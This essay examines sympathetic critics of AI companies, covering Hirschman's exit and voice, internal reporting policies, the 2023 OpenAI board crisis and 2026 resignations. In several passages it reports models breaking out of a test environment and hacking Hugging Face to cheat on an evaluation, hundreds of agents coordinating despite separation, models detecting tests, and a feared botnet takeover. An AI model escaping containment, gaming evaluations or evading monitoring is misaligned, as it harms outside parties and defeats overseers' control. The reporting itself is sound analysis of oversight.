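# Sympathetic critics and loyal opposition in AI safety

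## Who counts as a sympathetic critic, and how to tell whether one changed anything

A sympathetic critic in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) shares the stated goal of a company or policy but disputes how the people in charge pursue it. The goal is usually AI safety, which means keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, including a loss of human control over them. These critics include researchers at AI companies, people who have resigned or lost their jobs there, outside organisations that test the companies' models, and advocacy groups. They form a loyal opposition when they organise and accept the purpose and legitimacy of the institution they criticise. That phrase goes back to a House of Commons debate on 10 April 1826 in which, according to Hansard, the parliamentary record, John Hobhouse drew a laugh by speaking of "his majesty's opposition". The word "loyal" came later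 and conveys that members may oppose a government's measures while staying faithful to the Crown or constitution behind it.

The companies that train the most capable general models, known as frontier companies, largely write their own safety rules and hold most of the evidence about whether they follow them. Anyone who can criticise them in detail is likely to work there, to have worked there, or to have access by agreement. The companies and outside groups that come up most often are these:

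- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models; Sam Altman is its chief executive.
- Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, makes the Claude models; Dario Amodei is its chief executive.
- Google DeepMind, under Demis Hassabis, is Google's AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models.
- SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the Grok models.
- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI.
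- Redwood Research is an AI safety research organisation that has worked with METR.
- The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that organises open letters on AI risk.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, argues for halting work on superhuman AI.
- ControlAI is a British nonprofit that campaigns on the same danger, partly through paid work with YouTube creators.
- The Midas Project is a watchdog that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises.
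- Encode is an advocacy group that lobbies for AI legislation.

Much of the recent argument concerns the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts a large repository of AI technology, to cheat on an evaluation (Kahn and Forlini, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, 2026). *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (InfoQ, 2026), an account of METR and Redwood researchers' inquiry at OpenAI, reports that about 700 agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had found a way to coordinate although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. By the end of September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had disclosed further cases of models breaking into or probing outside systems without permission (Lau, Frame and colleagues,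 *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

### Shared goal, disputed execution

By definition, a sympathetic critic must share the institution's goal and object to something in how the institution carries it out. The first condition is hard to apply because hardly anyone in the industry openly opposes safety. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared the term "AI safety" to "election integrity", which everyone supports but defines differently. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing voices and ideologies, so the disputants don't divide into two camps.

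A critic's demands are a better guide to whether they are sympathetic than the views they profess. If the institution could grant a demand in full and still do what it exists to do, the critic probably shares its goal.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired around the start of October 2026 easily count as sympathetic critics, whatever the reason for their firing. In a letter to the company's safety leadership, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang urged it to keep working with outside researchers, to preserve people's ability to monitor what models do, and to let its own safety staff talk openly with external ones. OpenAI could do all of that and still build models. It even said that it agreed with the recommendations, as NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported. Both sides also accepted that something had gone wrong that summer.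 Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) quotes a statement in which Altman called the Hugging Face intrusion "a significant security incident". They disagreed about whether OpenAI would keep its commitments, and about the firings. The company says the three mishandled sensitive information, which the researchers call a pretext.

Nate Soares is a borderline case. He co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and he told Kaste (2025), a reporter for NPR, that time is running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity. Leaders of the frontier companies have also warned of catastrophe, but a halt to superhuman AI would end the project for which their companies raise money and hire. Advocacy groups divide along a similar line. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that some want all work on superintelligent AI to stop at once, while others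 mainly want the public to see how little time may be left.

Whether Soares counts as a sympathetic critic depends on what he is criticizing. He is an opponent of OpenAI and Anthropic, but closer to a sympathetic critic of pacing, the policy of deliberately slowing the most advanced AI so that safety work can keep up. He thinks that policy is too weak. Loud demands for a halt from people in his position can raise or lower support for milder proposals, which researchers on social movements call the radical flank effect.

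Judged by his position in mid-September 2026, President Donald Trump fails both tests when the institution being criticized is a policy of slowing AI for safety's sake. He had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" and promised that his administration would not hinder the industry's growth. He objected to the policy's purpose, so he did not share a goal with its supporters and dispute only how to pursue it. The Internet Governance Project (2026) sets out a serious argument for his side without endorsing it: if the United States is racing a military adversary, its security depends on speed, and safety rules imposed in advance are roadblocks. According to the same analysis, many large players in AI are trying to believe both this argument and the case for slowing down. Because people can change their positions, a classification of this kind applies only to a position at a particular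 date. Lau and colleagues note that Trump went on to sign a safety accord with AI executives on 29 September.

### Why loyal people speak, and when anyone listens

The standard account of criticism from within comes from the economist Albert Hirschman. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) he considered how a firm, party or state in decline learns that something is wrong. Its customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or complain and argue for change, which he called voice. Economists had mostly studied exit. Hirschman had watched the Nigerian railways lose freight to lorries without improving, and he suggested that this was because the customers who cared most about good service had switched first and were no longer there to complain. The railways could also rely on public money, so losing revenue did not force them to reform.

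In Hirschman's account, loyalty delays exit. A dissatisfied member compares a fairly certain alternative outside the organisation with an uncertain chance that speaking up will improve things inside. On those prospects alone, leaving is often the better choice. Attachment to the organisation makes the member stay longer, and someone who has decided to stay has more reason to look for ways to be heard. But Hirschman did not think loyalty automatically led members to speak up. They can also wait silently for others to fix the problem, and an organisation with very loyal members can decline for a long time before anyone leaves.

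Voice also needs a credible threat of exit. Managers who know that a critic will never leave can listen politely and do nothing, without consequence. If they believe the critic might leave and would be hard to replace, ignoring the complaint becomes risky. But leaving can't be too easy, since people who can leave easily tend to go before they have argued. On this account, a safety researcher at a frontier company with an offer from a rival is well placed, provided the company minds losing safety researchers. A public resignation combines exit and voice, because the critic gives up the threat of leaving for one chance to be widely heard. A contract that forbids former employees to criticise the company removes that chance.

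Hirschman left open what sort of attachment makes people speak. The most useful answer is the psychologist Dominic Packer's normative conflict model. In this model, people who identify strongly with a group usually follow its norms, but they dissent when they think a norm is harming the group and want to change it. People who identify weakly are more likely to drift away. Packer and Chasteen tested the idea in four studies in *Loyal Deviance* (2010). In the first, strongly identified members who recalled past disagreements gave the group's interest as their motive. In two experiments, strongly identified people became willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm could harm their group, but not after thinking about how it could harm individuals.

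Later work applied the model to workplaces. *Loyal rebels?* (2017) examined constructive deviance, or breaking an organisation's rules for the organisation's own good. Working adults who identified more with their employer were more likely to break rules in this way only when the conflict caused them considerable psychological discomfort. So a committed employee may comply for years and then object strongly.

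In *Voices of Loyal Members*, Jung and Choi (2025) surveyed 455 cadets at a South Korean military academy and their supervisors. Cadets who identified more with the academy spoke up more, even after controlling for how well they got on with their superiors and how supported they felt. Speaking up was associated with better performance ratings only among cadets who identified strongly with the academy. This fits Hirschman's view that loyalty makes voice more effective as well as more frequent, though the evidence comes from one institution that encourages its members to speak. The survey also measured what supervisors thought of the speaker, not whether the academy changed anything.

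Research on how groups judge dissenters is less encouraging. *Redefining Loyalty*, a study of political dissenters, reviews work finding that groups are most likely to reject members whose dissent looks selfish or unjustified, and that they reject dissenters more when the group feels insecure about its standing. None of these studies took place in an AI company. If the pattern holds there, it is a problem for safety staff, because they have the most reason to speak after an incident, when their employer is under the most outside pressure.

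### Five questions about influence

A critic can speak, and a company can change course a month later, without the one having caused the other. Five questions help to separate influence from coincidence:

1. What did the critics ask for? A specific, dated request can be compared with later conduct. A general warning fits almost any outcome.
2. What did the institution plan before they spoke? Critics earn little credit for a step that was already coming, although they may have kept the institution from dropping it.
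3. What did it do afterwards? A new rule, a signed contract or a paused project counts. A statement of agreement, such as OpenAI's reply to its three former researchers, does not count until some action follows.
4. What else could explain the change? Candidates include an accident, a lawsuit, a new law, a rival's announcement and bad press.
5. Did the change last? A company can withdraw a voluntary commitment as freely as it made it.

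The 1826 debate is an easy case. The government wanted to pay the President of the Board of Trade £5,000 a year and give his second post, Treasurer of the Navy, to somebody else. George Tierney, for the opposition, wanted one man to keep both posts, with £2,000 added to the £3,000 he already received. Ministers won the vote by only 87 to 76. At the same sitting George Canning, the foreign secretary, abandoned the plan, citing the small majority, and accepted the opposition's arrangement. Hansard records the request, the prior plan, the reversal and the motive, and there was hardly any time for another cause to intervene. Only the fifth question needs later evidence, because the House had merely ordered a bill. Critics of an AI company, however, lack the votes that Hobhouse's side had.

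The effect of criticism in September 2026 is much harder to judge. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning early in the month, and Anthropic disclosed another intrusion the next day. Amodei then called on the industry to slow down, Altman followed, and on 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. NPR reports that the Hugging Face hack had contributed to Coxon's resignation, and the same hack gave the companies their own reasons to slow down. When one event influences both the critic and the company, the order in which they act proves little. Better evidence would be a measure that the critics had specifically requested and that the incident alone would not have suggested, or a document showing that executives had planned otherwise.

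### Main episodes, 2020 to 2026

- December 2020: Google and Timnit Gebru, co-leader of its AI ethics team, parted after a dispute over a paper on language models.
- 2021: Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic.
- March 2023: Elon Musk and others called for a six-month moratorium on training models more powerful than GPT-4, in an open letter that Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) covered.
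- May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in order to speak freely about AI's dangers.
- September 2023: Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules on the safeguards its models need as they grow more capable.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.
- May 2024: Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling future superhuman AI, resigned and criticised the company in public.
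- May 2024: Journalists revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements barred former staff from criticising it, and the company dropped the terms.
- June 2024: Current and former employees of frontier companies published a letter claiming a "right to warn" the public.
- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that some of the companies' employees had supported.
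- April 2025: Twelve former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Musk's lawsuit over the company's restructuring.
- May 2025: OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.
- September 2025: California enacted SB 53, which protects some whistleblowers at frontier companies.
- October 2025: Nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI made public the subpoenas it had sent them.
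- February 2026: Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.
- July 2026: After the Hugging Face hack, more than a thousand staff of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for pacing.
- September 2026: Coxon resigned from Anthropic.
- September 2026: Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up state frameworks for certifying AI evaluators and registering AI auditors.
- September 2026: Amodei promised outside evaluators embedded access to Anthropic's systems, and Altman said OpenAI would match him.
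- September 2026: The heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump.
- October 2026: Balesni, Korbak and Wang published their letter to OpenAI's safety leadership.

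## Raising concerns inside the company

Most objections inside a frontier company begin as ordinary conversations between colleagues, which OpenAI prefers. Its Raising Concerns Policy of 12 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026) states that worries about AI safety are often best raised in research, launch and policy discussions, because judging them takes a lot of context. Managers must listen and pass serious issues upwards. Only people near the top have published authority to stop a release.

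The table shows who has it at the two companies with the most detailed public rules. The OpenAI entries follow the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, the company's safety framework. The Anthropic entries follow the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) before its February 2026 rewrite.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Passes concerns on; no published power over a release | No published power over a release |
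| Safety team | Tests the model and its safeguards | Tests the model and its safeguards |
| Safety committee or officer | The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff, makes a recommendation | The Responsible Scaling Officer decides jointly with the chief executive |
| Chief executive | Decides, in person or through a delegate, and may accept the remaining risk | Decides jointly with the Responsible Scaling Officer |
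| Board | Can reverse the decision; its Safety and Security Committee can delay a release | Learns of the decision; can replace the chief executive |

At OpenAI, the safety committee advises the chief executive, who makes the decision. If he rejects an objection, the only place left to appeal inside the company is the board, and directors can act only on information that reaches them. People can also bypass a committee. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine containing GPT-4 in India before a joint OpenAI-Microsoft safety board had approved it.

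Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust above management, whose members hold no Anthropic shares and can choose a majority of the company's directors. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside review of its Risk Reports, in which the company argues that the benefits of its models justify their dangers (Anthropic, 2026). thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report.

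### The formal reporting lines

An OpenAI employee who can't resolve a concern with colleagues can take it to the Compliance team or report it anonymously through the Integrity Line, which OpenAI opened in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). How the company handles the concern depends on how the employee frames it.

OpenAI treats alleged breaches of the law or company policy, including intentional violations of its AI safety policies, as possible misconduct. Investigators gather documents and interview the people involved. The company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days.

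OpenAI has a different procedure for employees who think a safeguard is too weak or a new capability too dangerous. Compliance consults experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can send the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. It can also close the matter if it concludes that this is a business or policy decision and the right people are already handling it. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation.

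This procedure can help when executives don't know about a problem, but it helps much less when they know and have decided to accept it. OpenAI asks staff to consider whether such a decision was well meant, reasoned and debated, and adds that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is reasonable up to a point, because many objections will be mistaken and a company that gave every objector a veto would struggle to release anything. But the people who judge whether the debate was good enough may be the same people whose view prevailed.

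Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), a commentary by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative, anonymous reports go through NAVEX, an outside hotline provider, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, at the time. An officer who helped approve a release would therefore also receive complaints that the release broke the rules. Complaints about Kaplan went to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister. In March 2026 Anthropic published an update that added reporting channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

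What employees can report through this line depends on how many firm rules Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains. In the February 2026 rewrite, the company replaced some of its earlier commitments with a safety roadmap whose goals it describes as "not hard commitments". An employee can't report a missed goal as a breach if missing it is allowed. But all full-time staff see the unredacted roadmap, so they can at least compare the company's plans with its work and object through ordinary channels.

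In October 2024 Anthropic publicly listed four areas where it had not met the letter of its policy. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. It judged the risk minimal in every case, and it lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. The company said it had found these lapses in its own review, so they are not evidence of whether the reporting line works.

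No frontier company had published regular figures on reports and their outcomes by December 2025, according to AIWI, though Anthropic had informally given METR some information about usage. Several companies did not even publish their rules. In survey answers collected in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI (now SpaceXAI) said its policy was private and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer.

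OpenAI's policy was still the most complete in January 2026, when the company expanded it from three pages to thirteen. AIWI had sent OpenAI a critique of the old version, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new one wholly or partly met eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations. It is unclear how much credit AIWI deserves, because OpenAI said it had begun the revision before the critique arrived. The new policy still offered no appeal, no direct route to the board's safety committee for an employee who disagrees with the outcome, and no commitment to report on how staff use the system. AIWI also could not tell how independent Compliance is of the executives whose decisions it may have to question.

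### Warnings before the 2026 incidents

The clearest public example of a concern that reached executives but led to no action is in a New York Times article of 29 September 2026, also published as Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). It describes emails that two OpenAI employees sent to top executives months before the company's models broke out of their test environments. They worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests meant to gauge their abilities and keep them secure. Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no safeguards afterwards.

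OpenAI disputes that it neglects safety. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that it takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts promptly on security flaws that outside researchers report, according to a Chinese-language summary of the article by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. He also acknowledged that the company needed to improve its safety work faster, and said that it had slowed some AI development and was changing how it researches and tests models. He does not deny the exchange of emails in the parts of his answer that the summary includes.

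If the account is right, the executives had the warning and put the schedule first. Under the January 2026 policy, Compliance could have looked at such a case, found that senior people were already dealing with it, and gone no further. According to the summary, employees also said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman is not deeply involved. The published account does not establish whether the two employees tried the Integrity Line, or whether the board's safety committee heard of their emails.

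The warning also doesn't show that better monitoring would have prevented the break-out, though monitoring might have caught the agents earlier. But the warning was about the kind of testing in which the failure later happened, so it is better evidence than a general complaint that the company moves too fast.

### The board crisis of November 2023

Unlike Compliance, a board can overrule or remove a chief executive. OpenAI's directors tried to remove the chief executive, Altman, in 2023. The board had six members: Altman, Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They ran the nonprofit that controlled the business, and their duty was to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors.

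In October 2023 Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions* with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. The paper is about costly signals, meaning promises that others can believe because breaking them would hurt whoever made them. As one example, it compares Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot favourably with OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT, which had pushed competitors to hurry.

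Altman was angry. That November, The New York Times reported that he had emailed colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner, and that criticism from a director was dangerous while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as academic work. She said in a 2024 interview that Altman had then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

The paper was only part of the conflict. In 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He was one of the company's most senior scientists and sat on its board at the time, but he kept the memo from Altman because he feared that Altman would make the discussions disappear.

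The board dismissed Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It gave no examples. Brockman lost his place as chair and resigned the same day, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, soon offered both men jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated Altman. They also complained that the directors had never backed up their allegations.

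Within five days of the dismissal, Altman had a deal to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust had caused the dismissal, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He rejoined the board that month.

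I don't think the review implies that the crisis had little to do with safety. Toner has also said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and directors can't oversee safety if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but not enough support to keep him out. In Hirschman's terms, the staff made a credible threat of exit, which helped Altman. Many of them stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, though loyalty to Altman and anger at an unexplained decision probably mattered too. The episode shows that a board's formal authority may not be enough to remove a popular chief executive, though a board that had prepared its case and shown the staff some evidence might have done better.

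### What company hotlines have achieved elsewhere

The best large-scale evidence on internal reporting comes from *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch. Their data came from NAVEX, the provider Anthropic uses, and covered more than 1.2 million reports by employees of publicly traded American companies, according to their 2018 article about the research in *Harvard Business Review*. They compared how heavily employees used each company's system with the lawsuits and government fines the company later faced.

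In the 2018 article, companies whose use of the reporting system was one standard deviation higher, a fairly large difference, had 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over three years and paid 20.4 per cent less in settlements. Stubben and Welch take this as a sign that heavy use reflects staff who trust the system and managers who act on what they hear, rather than more wrongdoing, which should lead to more lawsuits as well as more reports. But the study shows only an association, and well-run companies may have more reports and fewer lawsuits without one causing the other.

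I am fairly confident that at AI companies, too, a hotline that hardly anyone uses is no proof that all is well. I am less confident that the effect sizes would carry over. Ordinary hotline reports concern things like harassment, theft and false accounts, where a rule exists and an investigator can often find out whether someone broke it. A researcher who thinks a model's safeguards are too weak is forecasting a rare event, and colleagues with the same facts may disagree. Lawsuits and fines are also a poor measure of catastrophic risk, since a company can run a serious risk for years without anyone suing it.

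### Why successful objections are hard to see

The public record makes internal channels look worse than they are. When a manager delays a launch because of an employee's concern, the employee has no reason to call a reporter, and the company rarely announces what nearly went wrong. The public is more likely to hear about a concern the manager rejected, because the employee may then resign, leak or sue.

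This effect could be large. Suppose employees raise 1,000 serious objections and their companies accept 800 of them. If 1 per cent of the accepted objections and 25 per cent of the refused ones become public, outsiders would hear of 8 successes and 50 failures. They would see a failure rate of 86 per cent when the real rate is 20 per cent.

AIWI cites a figure that 75 per cent of successful whistleblower cases at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, in 2021 involved people who had first reported inside their company. The figure doesn't measure how often internal reporting works, because employees whose companies fixed the problem had little left to report to the regulator. AIWI also notes that 95 per cent of the retaliation cases the regulator has documented involved people who had reported internally first. Estimating the risk of retaliation would also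 require knowing how many people reported internally and suffered none.

Accidents also bias which ignored warnings become public. Journalists had reason to look for ignored warnings at OpenAI because its models had escaped. If executives had overruled the same two employees and nothing had happened, the emails would probably have stayed private.

In the same week, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, as Lau and colleagues report. Employees may have helped bring about that decision by arguing for it privately, though the summer's incidents had also given executives their own reasons for it.

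Some failures stay hidden too. People who lose an argument often stay and keep quiet, while others fear dismissal or never speak up. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in several industries for a 2003 study, and 85 per cent recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's whistleblowing policy. Internal objections could therefore succeed much more often than they appear to in the news, while many concerns are never raised.

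## Resigning in public

Employees who lose an argument inside a company can still resign and publish their reasons. They are easier to believe because they have seen the company at work, and because few people would give up that much money in salary and shares to spread a claim they thought false. A resignation is also easier for journalists to report than a worry that has grown over several years, because it happens on a particular day.

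Besides losing money, a critic who resigns stops seeing new test results and plans, and their inside knowledge soon goes out of date because companies replace their best models every few months. Former colleagues no longer hear the critic in meetings, and managers have less reason to negotiate with someone who has already left. The sacrifice is evidence that the critic is sincere, but not that the critic's forecasts are correct.

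### Leaving to found a competitor

The most consequential departures from OpenAI were quiet. In December 2020 the company announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving and that several colleagues planned to join his next project. They founded Anthropic in 2021 and published no list of complaints. Amodei said in a 2024 interview that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own vision.

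In Hirschman's terms this was exit with very little public voice, but a competitor can put pressure on its founders' old employer in ways that a letter can't. Amodei (2026) calls the method a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few candidates have done so.

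That is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, but at least one public sequence of events fits it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a safety framework in May 2024. Governments were asking for such documents at the same time, so the later frameworks can't be credited to Anthropic alone.

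The drawback is that the founders added another company to the race. Amodei accepts that his strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning by September 2026. The founders' exit changed the industry by creating Anthropic, but whether it made the industry safer depends on how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without a third strong competitor, which nobody can observe.

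### Jan Leike and the promised computing power

Jan Leike publicly criticized OpenAI when he resigned in May 2024. He and Ilya Sutskever, who left the same week, had led the company's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much more capable than people. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. In July 2023, OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, so outsiders could compare his complaint with a public commitment. Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had never kept that promise.

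Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company then dissolved the team and spread its work among other research groups. On 28 May it announced the board's Safety and Security Committee, which may have been partly a response to Leike. But he had asked for more effort and resources for safety, not a new committee, and OpenAI was also being criticized that month over its exit agreements. Also on 28 May, Leike said he was joining Anthropic, where he could continue the same research. He therefore gave up less by resigning than someone with nowhere to go would have.

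### The resignations of early 2026, and an essay that October

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a letter saying that the world was "in peril". Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* reports that he had led the Safeguards Research Team since its formation and had developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He wrote about a series of connected crises that extended beyond AI. He said little about Anthropic itself, though the article quotes his remark that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". In the most widely circulated lines, he named no decision that Anthropic could reverse and no measure that it could adopt.

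Zoë Hitzig, an economist who resigned from OpenAI the same week, was much more specific. In an essay in The New York Times, she objected to the company's plan for advertising in ChatGPT. Users had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and she feared that the company would come under growing pressure to use this record to manipulate them. She did not call all advertising wrong, and she suggested alternatives, such as charging businesses more to subsidise free users or giving an independent body control over the data. OpenAI could have adopted any of these and stayed in business, but it had already begun testing the advertisements and continued after she left.

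David Robinson also chose a long essay, which The Atlantic published in October 2026. OpenAI replied to it. An essay has more room for evidence and qualifications than a thread on X, and a company's reply lets readers compare the two accounts. Robinson's essay came out after the pledges and pauses of September, so it can't have caused them.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Coxon's resignation reached far more people than any of these. He was 27 and had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from enormous amounts of data. His work made models more capable, although some outlets called him a safety researcher. He was therefore better placed to see how fast models were improving than to judge the safeguards.

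He almost certainly posted on Tuesday, 8 September. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post from his thread timestamped 12:04 a.m. on 9 September, when it was still Tuesday in California. The Associated Press story in MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) also gives Tuesday, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, gives Monday.

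In seven posts, Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human ability and helps to build its own successors. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well but were racing anyway, because they trusted no other company to build superintelligence responsibly. He also wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he called on other staff to rethink their work.

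He did not allege a specific breach of Anthropic's rules. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. But he expected the pressure to race to make it cut corners, and he thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pressing on. He also said that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them, which makes them harder to monitor.

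Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and had left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He therefore gained nothing from talking up Anthropic's value, though he still owned shares in OpenAI, the other company he was criticising. His short stay gave sceptics a reason to doubt him. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces a reply from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised at such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Bremmer's figure conflicts with Coxon's own and leaves out his time at OpenAI, but even a few months is not long to learn how a company makes its hardest decisions.

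### What his colleagues confirmed

Coxon's colleagues answered much of that doubt. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Within 90 minutes of Coxon's post, he wrote that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

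Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, posted his own thread in a personal capacity. According to Nolan, Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. He thought existing techniques could only nudge models towards better behaviour. Other current staff joined in. Anna Wang, who had moved to Anthropic from Google DeepMind, said the worry was common among her peers. Drake Thomas wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1 per cent better chance of survival.

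These replies support some of Coxon's claims more than others. Hubinger was answering the post about what AI developers believe, and he added that he thought Anthropic was "trying its best", which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge that neither company was acting responsibly. The replies are good evidence that senior people at Anthropic feared a catastrophe, but weaker evidence of how large the danger is, because colleagues who share information and assumptions can share mistakes. The fear was also not new. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI.

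Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a technology blogger's account of the episode. The same account gives about 6 million for Leike's resignation and about 1 million for Sharma's. Each display of a post counts as a view, so these figures overstate how many people saw the posts. Views also fell further down the thread. Zeteo's 10 September copy of the post about extinction shows 24.1 million views, when the opening post had already passed 115 million.

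Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning spread when so many others had not. paddo favours the explanation that current employees confirmed it, which made a private belief public. This is plausible, because Hubinger's reply came early and alone had more than 40 million views. But Coxon also had help from the press. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before he posted, which indicates that he had prepared the announcement with journalists. Readers had also spent the summer hearing about models that broke out of tests, an advantage that neither Leike nor Sharma had.

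### The pledges and pauses of September

On 12 September, four days after the resignation, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

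His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access close to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify that everyone complies.

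Anthropic committed only to the first. The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. They were closer on the danger than on the remedy. Coxon had written that the solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", but Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

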